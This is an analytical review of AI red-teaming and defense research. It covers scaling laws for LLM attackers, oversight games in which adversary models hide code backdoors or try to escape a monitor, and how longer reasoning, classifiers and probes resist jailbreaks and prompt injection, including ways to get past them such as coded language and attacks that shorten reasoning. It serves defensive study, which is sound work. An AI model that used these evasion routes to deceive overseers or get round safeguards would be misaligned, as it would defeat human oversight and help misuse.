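Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, had language models attack other language models with methods that imitate human testers. They tried more than 500 pairs of attacker and target, which varied in family, size and capability. The capability gap is the attacker's capability minus the target's, both measured by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects.

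More capable models were better attackers, and attack success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Panfilov and colleagues used these trends to derive a scaling law that predicts attack success from the capability gap. Attack success also correlated with high scores on the social science parts of MMLU-Pro, and they concluded that developers should measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are.

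Persuasion plausibly helps, since these attacks consist of talking a model into something. But the correlation is weak evidence about which skill matters, because a model that does well on psychology questions usually does well on physics questions too. A better test would compare attackers with the same overall score but different social science scores.

### Reading success rates off a curve

An invented example shows how a law of this kind works. It uses odds because percentages are misleading near the top of a benchmark. A model that goes from 98 to 99 percent has halved its errors, while one that goes from 50 to 51 percent has barely changed. Let R be the attacker's odds of answering a benchmark question correctly, divided by the target's odds. A simple curve is then

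ρ / (1 − ρ) = B · R^k

where ρ is the attack success rate, B is the odds of success when the two models are equally capable, and k sets how strongly the gap matters. The logarithm of R is the capability gap. The table uses B = 1 and k = 2, which are not measured values.

| Attacker's benchmark score | Success against a target that scores 80% | Success against a target that scores 90% |
|---|---|---|
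| 50% | 6% | 1% |
| 67% | 20% | 5% |
| 80% | 50% | 16% |
| 90% | 84% | 50% |

For the target that scores 80 percent, the odds of a correct answer are 4 to 1. An attacker that scores 50 percent has odds of 1 to 1, so R is 1/4. The odds of a successful attack are then 1 to 16, a success rate of about 6 percent. An attacker that scores 80 percent succeeds half the time against the same target.

### If both sides improve together

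On this curve, the success rate depends only on relative capability. If attacker and target both improve from 80 to 90 percent on the benchmark, attacks still succeed half the time. If only the target improves, the success rate falls from 50 to 16 percent. A human expert working without AI help is close to a fixed attacker, and would find each generation of models harder to break. A model that stays in service for years faces newer, more capable attackers. If they improve from 80 to 90 percent while the model stays at 80, the success rate against it rises from 50 to 84 percent.

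The constant success rate depends on three assumptions. The first is that attackers can get models that are as capable as the target and willing to help them. If the best models refuse and attackers use older or openly available ones, the success rate depends on how far those models are behind the target. The second is that attackers keep the same budget, since more attempts would raise the success rate at any capability gap. The third is that the benchmark can still distinguish between models, which it can't do once they all score close to 100 percent.

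The most important assumption is that B stays the same. B depends partly on the target's safety training and other defenses, so it reflects the developer's effort. The curve shows what happens if each new model resists an equally capable attacker as well as the last one did, but not how much the developer has to spend to achieve that.

Keeping the success rate constant also doesn't keep risk constant if each successful attack does more harm. Suppose a successful jailbreak of the new model does ten times as much harm, because the model contains more knowledge about dangerous subjects. To keep expected harm constant, the developer would have to cut the success rate from 50 to 5 percent, which on the invented curve means reducing B from 1 to 1/19. The requirement curve therefore depends on both relative capability, which affects how often attacks succeed, and absolute capability, which affects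 how much harm each success does.

### Newer models as attackers

Later tests confirm that language models can be effective attackers, but also show that a benchmark score is a poor measure of attack skill. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025), four reasoning models received written instructions, then planned and carried out conversations with nine target models. The paper reports 97.14 percent success on 70 harmful requests across all attacker-target pairs. That is 68 out of 70, so the figure probably counts the requests on which at least one pair succeeded. If so, it doesn't give the success rate of a typical pair and can't be used to check the capability-gap curve.

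OpenAI's work on prompt injection separates attack skill from general capability more clearly. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection contest. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, did roughly as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack for each scenario. It did better when it could test drafts on the target and revise them. Its general capability was the same in both tests, so the difference came from the tools and the extra queries.

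OpenAI trained GPT-Red specifically to attack, by having it play against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red was rewarded for successful attacks, and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their original tasks. It succeeded in far more scenarios than either version of GPT-5.5 did, so a developer who tested a model only against general-purpose models of equal capability would underestimate what a specialised attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues also used GPT-Red in training GPT-5.6, which they describe as their most robust model against prompt injection, so a specialised attacker can also help defenders if they have it first.

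The target's safety training can also affect attack success more than its capability does. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on three Anthropic models using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was. On the requests and attacks that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.76 percent for Opus 4.8, 2.72 percent for Fable 5 and 8.19 percent for Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 is more capable than Fable 5, as a successor usually is, the capability gap alone would predict a lower success rate against Fable 5.1. The most likely explanation is that the models' safeguards differ, which corresponds to a change in B.

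### Rating overseers and adversaries

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) is the closest oversight equivalent to the red-teaming study. It treats scalable oversight, in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones, as a game between an overseer and an adversary that tries to get past it. Fourteen language models played both roles against one another.

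They scored the players with Elo ratings, which come from chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G is the overseer's rating and H is the adversary's. Equal ratings mean even chances, and a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary in each game. For general capability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

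Engels and colleagues expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages. Below some threshold, a model can't play at all, and small gains in capability don't help. Above it, skill rises linearly with capability. Eventually the model plays as well as the game allows and its skill levels off, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. All three stages appeared in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy. For the oversight games, the researchers used a statistical criterion to decide which of the flat stages the data supported.

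The slopes of these lines differed between the four games:

| Game | What the overseer tries to do | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy among the players | Both sides improve, the overseers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves and the debaters don't |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | The adversary improves much faster than the reviewer |
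| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The monitor improves and the AI changes little |

The result here can change even when the capability gap stays fixed, unlike on the red-teaming curve. Suppose each point of general capability gives the overseer one point in the game and the adversary two. If both models gain 100 general points, the gap in general capability stays the same, but the overseer loses 100 points relative to the adversary in the game. An overseer that used to win half the time would then win only 36 percent. When the overseer gains more per point, as in Mafia, equal growth helps the overseer. The effect of absolute capability on oversight therefore depends on the task, so designers of oversight methods can try to choose tasks that favour the overseer.

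### What a chain of overseers would cost

If one overseer is too weak to check a much stronger model, a developer could use a chain of models. A trusted model would check a slightly stronger one, which would then become the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed. A smaller capability gap makes each step easier, but it also requires more steps, which adds chances to fail.

When both sides have a slope of 1, the formula of Engels and colleagues for a chain of n equal steps can be written as

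P = (1 + 10^((D/n − T)/400))^(−n)

where D is the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and T is the overseer's advantage in the game when both sides are equally capable. If T is 0, a chain makes things worse. With a gap of 400 points, one overseer succeeds 9 percent of the time and a chain of two succeeds 6 percent of the time.

Chains help when the game favours the overseer. The next table uses T = 800, which means the overseer wins 99 percent of games against an equally capable adversary.

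| Gap in general rating | Success with one overseer | Best number of steps | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91% | 2 | 94% |
| 800 | 50% | 5 | 88% |
| 1,200 | 9% | 7 | 83% |
| 1,600 | 1% | 9 | 78% |

The best number of steps grows roughly in proportion to the gap. Engels and colleagues show that it approaches one step for every 174 points when the game strongly favours the overseer. Their theory doesn't quantify the resources a step requires, but each one needs an intermediate model and a round of checking. Even with the best number of steps, the failure rate rises from 6 to 22 percent in the table, so lengthening the chain isn't enough to keep it constant. In games this favourable to the overseer, the formula implies that doubling the gap roughly doubles the failure rate. To prevent that, the developer would also have to increase the overseer's advantage by about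 120 points for each doubling.

These costs still don't give an elasticity, because an elasticity requires a percentage change in capability and Elo ratings only measure differences. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so a model rated 1,300 isn't 30 percent more capable than one rated 1,000.

### The estimates at a 400-point gap

Engels and colleagues combined the chain formula with the fitted lines for their four games. At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that the best chain would succeed 51.7 percent of the time in Debate, 13.5 percent in Mafia, 10.0 percent in Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent in Wargames. In a forum post, also titled *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they add that success quickly falls to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. In the paper, however, success in Debate levels off near 50 percent.

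Debate looks much better than the other games mainly because it is easier to win by luck. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7 percent success rate is hardly better than guessing. Random players almost never win the other three games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) correctly reports that the study found the highest success rate at a fixed gap in debate, but the different chance levels make this a poor reason to prefer debate.

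All four figures are also extrapolations. The models in the experiments had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest observable gap was 274 points. The experiments tested only single steps of oversight. The estimates for chains assume that the fitted lines continue and that one step's result doesn't affect the next. If an overseer missed a flaw and passed it on to the next overseer, the later steps could fail together.

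### From games to real oversight

The games leave out much of what would make real oversight hard. The adversaries behaved deceptively because they were instructed to, and Engels and colleagues note that models trained to behave adversarially would be a more realistic test. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped, so winning meant telling a convincing story about an escape. A monitor that did well in this game might still miss a real escape attempt.

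The steep slope in Backdoor Code, the most worrying result, is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects programming ability. An adversary lost if the reviewer noticed the hidden fault or if the altered program didn't work as required. More capable adversaries won more often because they wrote more working programs. Among working programs, those written by stronger models were no more likely to get their hidden faults past the reviewer. But the faults were simple and often obvious to people, so the experiment can't show whether stronger models would be better at hiding subtle ones.

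AI judges may also be poor substitutes for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same and varied the judge. People corrected their judgments through debate, but the weaker models didn't. If human judges can learn from a debate that a weak model can't follow, estimates based on weak models could be too pessimistic about human oversight. The paper also avoids using a debater's accuracy on the questions to measure its skill. A debater defending a false answer must argue persuasively against what it knows, which is a different ability from answering correctly.

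The best method of oversight may depend on the capability gap. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step and try to reach a consensus. The collaborative format improved results by 6.3 percent on average for the weakest judge, but made them 3.7 and 2.8 percent worse for two stronger judges. The researchers suggest that strong judges can learn from the conflict between debaters, while weak judges find a consensus easier to check. The comparison used only one pair of advising models, so the pattern may not hold generally. If it does, a curve fitted only to debate results would underestimate how well a weak overseer could do by switching to another format as the gap widened.

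## The running cost of defense: longer reasoning and separate classifiers

A developer pays for the compute used in adversarial training once per model, but other defenses add to the cost of every answer, including answers to the great majority of users, who mean no harm. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can take more steps on each request. A developer can also run separate classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs. Longer reasoning works against some attacks and does little against others. Classifiers have a better record. Anthropic first reported that they added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, and about a year later it reported roughly 1 percent.

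### Longer reasoning under attack

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They varied the compute the models used for reasoning and the attacker's resources, and measured how often attacks succeeded at each combination. They didn't train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind of attack to expect.

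Many of the tests used mathematics problems, where it is clear whether an attack has worked. The model received a problem, a block of text written by the attacker, and an instruction to ignore that block. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or the right answer times 7. One attack filled the block with examples of such wrong answers, as in many-shot jailbreaking. In another, a language model made up to 25 attempts and learned from each failure.

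On these problems, the success rate of many-shot attacks of any given length fell toward zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few cases the rate rose before it fell. With very little reasoning, the model apparently couldn't work out that the attacker wanted the answer multiplied by 7, so the attack failed. Longer reasoning also worked against prompt injections planted in a web page that the model had to read, cutting their success rate to zero in most settings.

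Longer reasoning helped the models resist harmful requests that used a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks. But a language model that was free to rewrite the requests succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the grading. The rewritten requests often had no obvious bad intent, so a helpful answer might not break OpenAI's rules even though the grader counted it as a failure. For example, a model that refused to explain how to plagiarise academic work would describe how people had done it in the past.

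That explanation is plausible, but it doesn't help a developer much. Longer reasoning seems to help a model apply a clear rule, but rules about dangerous knowledge are often unclear because the same facts have harmless uses.

### An exchange rate between reasoning and attack

Most of the paper's plots show reasoning compute on the horizontal axis, the attacker's resources on the vertical axis, and attack success as a colour. A line through points of the same colour shows how much reasoning compute must increase to keep attack success constant as the attacker's resources grow. The paper doesn't report fitted slopes for these lines, but its test with human attackers provides some numbers.

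Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning without knowing which level they faced. They continued until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each one at the other four levels.

| Reasoning level | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

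The number of attempts roughly doubled between the lowest and highest levels. The paper doesn't report how much compute each level used. If each used twice as much as the one below, the highest would use 16 times as much as the lowest, and the slope would be log 2.05 / log 16, or about 0.26. The defender would then have to use 16 times as much compute on reasoning to roughly double the number of attempts an attacker needs. With only 20 successes per level, chance could shift each average by about a fifth, so the three middle levels are indistinguishable.

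The developer also pays for longer reasoning on every request. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a developer who doubles the reasoning on all of them pays for extra reasoning on 10,000 requests to make one attack harder. However, longer reasoning usually improves ordinary answers too, and a developer who would pay for it anyway gets the added resistance to attacks at no extra cost. The developer can also reserve the longest reasoning for high-stakes requests.

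Attackers can interfere with a model's reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made the models reason less, which weakened o1-mini much more than o1-preview. A monitor could watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning was also a warning sign. At all but the lowest level, attacks succeeded more often on the 5 percent of cases with the most reasoning than on typical ones, apparently because the model got stuck in an unproductive loop.

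### When the attacker can read the reasoning

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They controlled reasoning length directly, from 100 to 16,000 tokens, by cutting the reasoning off at a limit or prompting the model to continue.

The smaller models also benefited from longer reasoning. QwQ-32B ignored about 35 percent of the instructions planted in its input when it reasoned for 100 tokens, and about 75 percent when it reasoned for 16,000. Its failure rate fell from about 65 to 25 percent while reasoning grew 160-fold, an average slope of about −0.19 on log-log axes. Longer reasoning also helped it keep a secret key from attackers, raising its success rate from about 60 to 80 percent. On harmful requests, longer reasoning again brought almost no gain. Qwen3-8B,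 for example, refused about 70 percent of them however long it reasoned.

These figures are based only on the final answer. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning instead, the trend reversed. As the reasoning of one 14-billion-parameter model grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of planted instructions that did not show up in it fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent.

Small risks add up over many tokens just as they do over repeated attacks. If each token of reasoning has a one-in-10,000 chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one does so is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000.

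How much this matters depends on the attack. A secret key that appears in visible reasoning has already leaked. But if a planted instruction appears in the reasoning and the model doesn't follow it, the attacker gains nothing, so the drop below 20 percent overstates the danger from prompt injection. Many developers hide their models' reasoning, which removes most of the problem. However, some models use outside tools while they reason, so a planted instruction could cause harm before the final answer, and attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal its hidden reasoning.

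### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can block a harmful answer even if the attacker has fooled the main model. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe an Anthropic system with two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt, and the other reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Both are language models trained on examples that other language models wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the list and retrains the classifiers.

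The researchers built two versions, and the best-known results come from different versions. In tests of the prototype, 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and nobody found one. But the prototype also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

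The updated version was practical. It refused 0.38 percentage points more ordinary requests than Claude did without classifiers, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000 conversations. This difference was not statistically significant. The updated version added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 to 4.4 percent.

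The refusal rate fell partly because the updated version used a narrower constitution, which covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved methods to the prototype's constitution, the system refused about 1.74 percent of traffic, still a large improvement on 44 percent. Attacks from the earlier tests also succeeded less often.

A public trial was a harder test than the machine-generated attacks. According to Anthropic's 2025 post *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours over a week attacking a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Four got the model to answer all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attacks were easier than they would normally be because an automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

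### The successor system

Classifiers that read prompts and answers separately can miss a harmful request scattered through a long prompt in harmless-looking pieces, or a harmful answer in coded language that makes sense only alongside the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that such tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74.2 percent to 49 percent with one and 32.3 percent with the other.

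To close the gap, they replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with one that reads the whole exchange. This improved resistance but took 50 percent more compute. They then reduced the compute with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

In the final version, the classifier that needs less compute is a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the main model's internal activations, the numbers the model produces anyway while it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a combined score from the two determines whether the system blocks the answer.

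The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak counts as serious if it gets a model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Classifier compute (original design = 100) | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
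| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The evidence on cost is stronger than the evidence on resistance to jailbreaks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which did not answer all eight questions. At the original design's rate, that many attempts would produce an average of 3.7 serious jailbreaks, and would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also changed half of the questions and raised the rewards between tests. The final system is probably harder to break than the original, but one jailbreak is too few to estimate by how much.

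A bounty programme can also miss jailbreaks that more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade of two classifiers, but experts working outside the programme found one with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Better design or a different target

The added cost fell from 23.7 percent to roughly 1 percent, a factor of about 24, but the two percentages are for different models. Sharma and colleagues calculated the first for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Anthropic gives the second for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a more expensive model. The same classifiers add a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model. If Opus cost five times as much to run, switching to it would by itself reduce 23.7 percent to 4.7 percent, and better design would account for only the remaining factor of about five.

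The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues avoids this problem because it measures the classifiers' own compute. That compute fell from 100 to 3.5 on a relative scale, a factor of about 29, which would explain the whole drop without any change of target. The two calculations disagree partly because the earlier percentage uses the prices Anthropic charged customers, which need not follow compute. The later comparison also used a rebuilt version of the original design, with a smaller answer classifier. The direct comparison is better evidence, so most of the reduction probably came from the defense itself.

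Reading the whole exchange multiplied the compute by 1.5. A newer classifier model and more efficient software then divided it by 3, the cascade by another 1.8, and the probe by about 8. The threefold saving came from general progress in running language models rather than new ideas about defense, and that progress also reduces the compute the guarded model needs.

The drop in wrongly refused requests is smaller in the direct comparison. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the original design, it refused only 0.073 percent of traffic, so the final system's rate is about a third lower. The final system refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate ones.

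Anthropic's models became more capable between the two measurements, so a plot of classifier compute against capability would slope downward, mostly because newer defenses use less of it. To find the effect of capability, Anthropic would have to use the same classifier design with an older and a newer model and measure how much classifier compute each needs for the same rate of serious jailbreaks.

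### How small a screening model can be

A classifier can't block content it can't interpret, so a small one will miss messages that an attacker and a very capable model exchange in a code it can't read. This is another form of the capability gap between an overseer and the system it oversees, and it could force developers to improve their classifiers with each new model. If a classifier had to grow in proportion to the main model, its cost would stay a fixed percentage of the cost of running that model, but the percentage would shrink as models grew if one classifier size were enough for all of them.

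Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes and found that larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false alarms. Larger prompt classifiers also did better on unfamiliar attacks. They did not repeat the test with main models of different sizes, so the result doesn't show how big a classifier has to be.

Anthropic's classifiers have become smaller relative to the models they guard. The prototype used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as both the classifier and the guarded model. The updated version guarded Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a later classifier, also built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, guarded Claude Opus 4. The probe is smaller still. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, it did better than a classifier one third the size of Haiku 4.5 and almost as well as Haiku 4.5. Combining the probe with Haiku 4.5 worked best, because they made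 different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues use Gemma 3, a family of open Google models, to illustrate how much compute a probe uses. A probe on the version with 27 billion parameters uses about 377,000 FLOP per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters uses about 8 billion FLOP per token, roughly 21,000 times as much.

The probe's compute also grows more slowly than the model's parameter count. It is proportional to the number of layers times their width (the number of activations in each), while a typical language model's parameter count grows with the number of layers times the square of their width. Doubling the number of layers and their width multiplies the parameters by eight and the probe's compute by four, an elasticity of log 4 / log 8, or two thirds. This assumes that a probe works equally well on a larger model, which none of these studies measured.

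There is some reason to expect that it would, because a model that understands a coded message must represent its meaning somewhere in its activations, where a probe might find it. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its answers. But the testers could reach the model only through its ordinary interface, and someone with a copy of the model could search directly for inputs that mislead the probe, as GCG searches for strings that get past a model's training. The probe also raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions than the separate classifiers did, which is one reason to have a second classifier check its decisions.

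Other developers and researchers use similar arrangements. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI filters conversations by topic before applying a classifier that uses more compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a study of probes for Google's models, reviews several experiments that used probes as a low-compute first stage. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same idea inside a single probe, which computes more complicated terms only when the simple ones give an uncertain result. On Gemma 3, this gave similar accuracy with a fraction of the compute.

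Any cascade has the weakness that the better classifier never checks what the first stage clears. The cost of a cascade also depends on how people use the model. If a more capable model attracted more questions about advanced biology, and the probe sent 11 percent of traffic to the second classifier instead of 5.5 percent, the cost of screening would roughly double with the same two classifiers.

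### Monitoring what models do

Anthropic's classifiers look for a few kinds of dangerous content in conversations. A developer may also want to check whether a model that uses tools is pursuing goals its user never gave it, which requires judging long sequences of actions. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip design for language models, reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers' copies of its Astra model for signs of misalignment, and that OpenAI describes the compute required as significant. The paper gives no percentage to compare with Anthropic's 1 percent.

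OpenAI also has a monitor that reasons about whether content breaks its rules. According to *Exstill*, smaller classifiers select the content this monitor examines, and it sometimes runs in parallel with the main model so that users don't have to wait. A late result matters little if the monitor is used to find accounts to ban, but a model with tools may already have sent the email or deleted the file by the time the monitor flags the problem.

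## Expert hours needed to break successive deployed systems

Classifiers and monitors add to a developer's costs, but they also make a system harder to attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) needed 10 minutes of expert time to find a universal jailbreak for one leading system, and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. Developers can evidently make a system much harder to break, but these times don't show how much safety effort that took or whether more capable systems need more.

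### Ten minutes and seven hours

For each of two systems released between 2024 and 2025, an expert tester looked for a universal jailbreak for requests about biological misuse. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes because an attack that worked on it was already public. For the second, the tester had to develop a new attack, which took over 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

Both tests covered the same subject and counted an attack as successful if the model complied at a high rate. The two attacks worked about equally well. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance may be a poor guide to risk, because it doesn't show whether the answers are accurate or whether a novice could use them. In general, though, AISI found that its universal jailbreaks elicited answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.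 It expects a novice would take far longer than an expert to develop an attack like the second one.

AISI doesn't identify the systems or their developers, so one company may have improved its defenses, or the second system may have come from a more careful company. Several companies added protections around that time, including new kinds of safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks. AISI doesn't say how much each one contributed.

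The two times also cover different kinds of work, because the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent discovering the public attack. If nobody had published it, the first system might have taken hours to break too. The factor of 40 therefore reflects both stronger defenses and the lack of a ready-made attack. Both matter to real attackers, who can read the same public sources, but the factor probably overstates how much the defenses improved.

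The time a search takes also depends on luck. If an expert had the same chance of finding a jailbreak in every hour of searching, a single 7-hour search would be consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an average anywhere from about 2 to 280 hours. Experts learn as they go, so real searches probably vary less, but one timed search per system is still very little data.

### Differences between subjects, companies and types of access

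In AISI's other comparisons, the expert time needed to break recent models varied almost as much as it did between the two systems released six months apart. Davies (2025) gave approximate times for several of these models in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his AISI team's work.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours | about 40 |
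| The same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | about 30 |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours | about 10 |

The comparison within one model best separates capability from effort, because the model was equally capable in both tests. One kind of request still took 30 times as long to unlock as the other. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in safeguards for a small set of dangerous subjects. Some of the companies' classifiers cover only those subjects and leave the rest to the model's own training.

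Biological misuse may also be easier to prevent than some other kinds. AISI notes that a developer can block a subject more freely when it has few harmless uses, because fewer ordinary users lose out. The same effort might therefore give less protection in a subject such as computer security, where attackers and defenders ask many of the same questions.

AISI thinks the differences between companies come mostly from how much each one spends on building and testing defenses, and which systems it chooses to protect best. Its testers work closely with several developers, so this is an informed judgment. But AISI publishes no figures for the developers' spending, so outsiders can't compare the hours needed to break a system with the effort put into protecting it.

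Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are much harder to protect. Users can cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any separate classifiers, and the developer can't repair downloaded copies. According to the summary published with Davies's talk, these models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

Even strong safeguards on a closed model can keep a capability from attackers only until open-weight models catch up. AISI put that lag at four to eight months in late 2025, based on outside data. For cyber capabilities, AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Even if a closed system took 1,000 hours to break, an attacker could wait a few months for an open-weight model with similar abilities. AISI still considers the delay valuable because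 it gives governments and companies time to prepare.

### Capability and robustness across models

AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested, including the most capable. It also compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how often attacks on those models succeeded, to see whether more capable models were harder to attack.

The attacks came from a public competition that AISI ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses. Participants tried to make AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) misbehave in a variety of situations (Zou et al., 2025). AISI selected attacks covering several kinds of malicious request and measured each model's robustness by their average success rate against it.

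A straight-line relationship with GPQA scores accounted for just under 10 percent of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097, a correlation of about 0.31). Davies described the trend as positive, with more capable models slightly more robust on average, but small compared with the 40-fold difference in expert time.

The most capable models are not clearly more robust than the others, which is evidence that a model's understanding of the situation is not the main influence on its robustness. Davies remembers that during his early work on jailbreaks, some people hoped smarter models would understand the situation well enough to refuse harmful requests however an attacker phrased them.

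A correlation of 0.31 is still consistent with a moderate effect of capability. With 20 models, for example, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.15 to 0.66. R² also measures how tightly the points cluster around the line rather than how steep the line is. If some companies protect their models much better than others do, the points will scatter widely even if capability has a large effect.

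The correlation also can't determine the elasticity of the requirement curve, because the plot doesn't include developers' effort. If the elasticity were 2 and every developer spent exactly as much as the curve requires, all the models would be equally robust, and the correlation with capability would be zero. It would also be zero if the elasticity were 0 and every developer spent the same amount. The data could look identical in the two cases, although the first would be far more expensive for developers.

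*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) argued that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a company could present ordinary capability progress as safety progress. The low correlation in the competition suggests that robustness to its human attackers doesn't rise with capability in the same way. If so, developers have to work on it separately.

### A later time and a result without one

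The next published time is in OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the company's tests of the model. OpenAI reports that AISI needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including requests to agents over several turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration error kept AISI from checking the final version.

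If expert time had kept rising 40-fold every six months, it would have gone from 7 hours to about 280 at the next step. The six-hour result is far below that, but it was for cyber misuse and the earlier times were for biology, so the comparison doesn't show that progress stopped. Cyber misuse may be harder to block, so six hours there could reflect a stronger defense than seven hours in biology.

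OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests by four private organisations on GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model from September 2026. Unlike ordinary users, the testers could see which layer of the defense had blocked an attack. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required the attack to produce forbidden help while leaving the model's abilities intact. But OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with cyberattacks, and the company says it added defenses against them.

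A search that finds nothing can still set a lower limit on the time an attack takes, if its length is known. If testers with a constant chance of success each hour had searched for 300 hours without finding a jailbreak, the average time needed would probably be at least 100 hours. OpenAI's account of the four organisations' work doesn't include their hours, so it can't be used to extend AISI's series.

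### Five models against the same attacks

OpenAI also tested five of its models on the same fixed sets of jailbreak prompts, without the classifiers that protect them in ordinary use. The table shows the percentage of attacks each model refused.

| Type of request | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5 | 5.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 | 97.3 |
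| Biology, severe | 12.1 | 10.3 | 73.0 | 81.3 | 98.2 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3 | 21.6 | 77.0 | 89.5 | 94.7 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0 | 48.3 | 89.3 | 90.5 | 98.3 |
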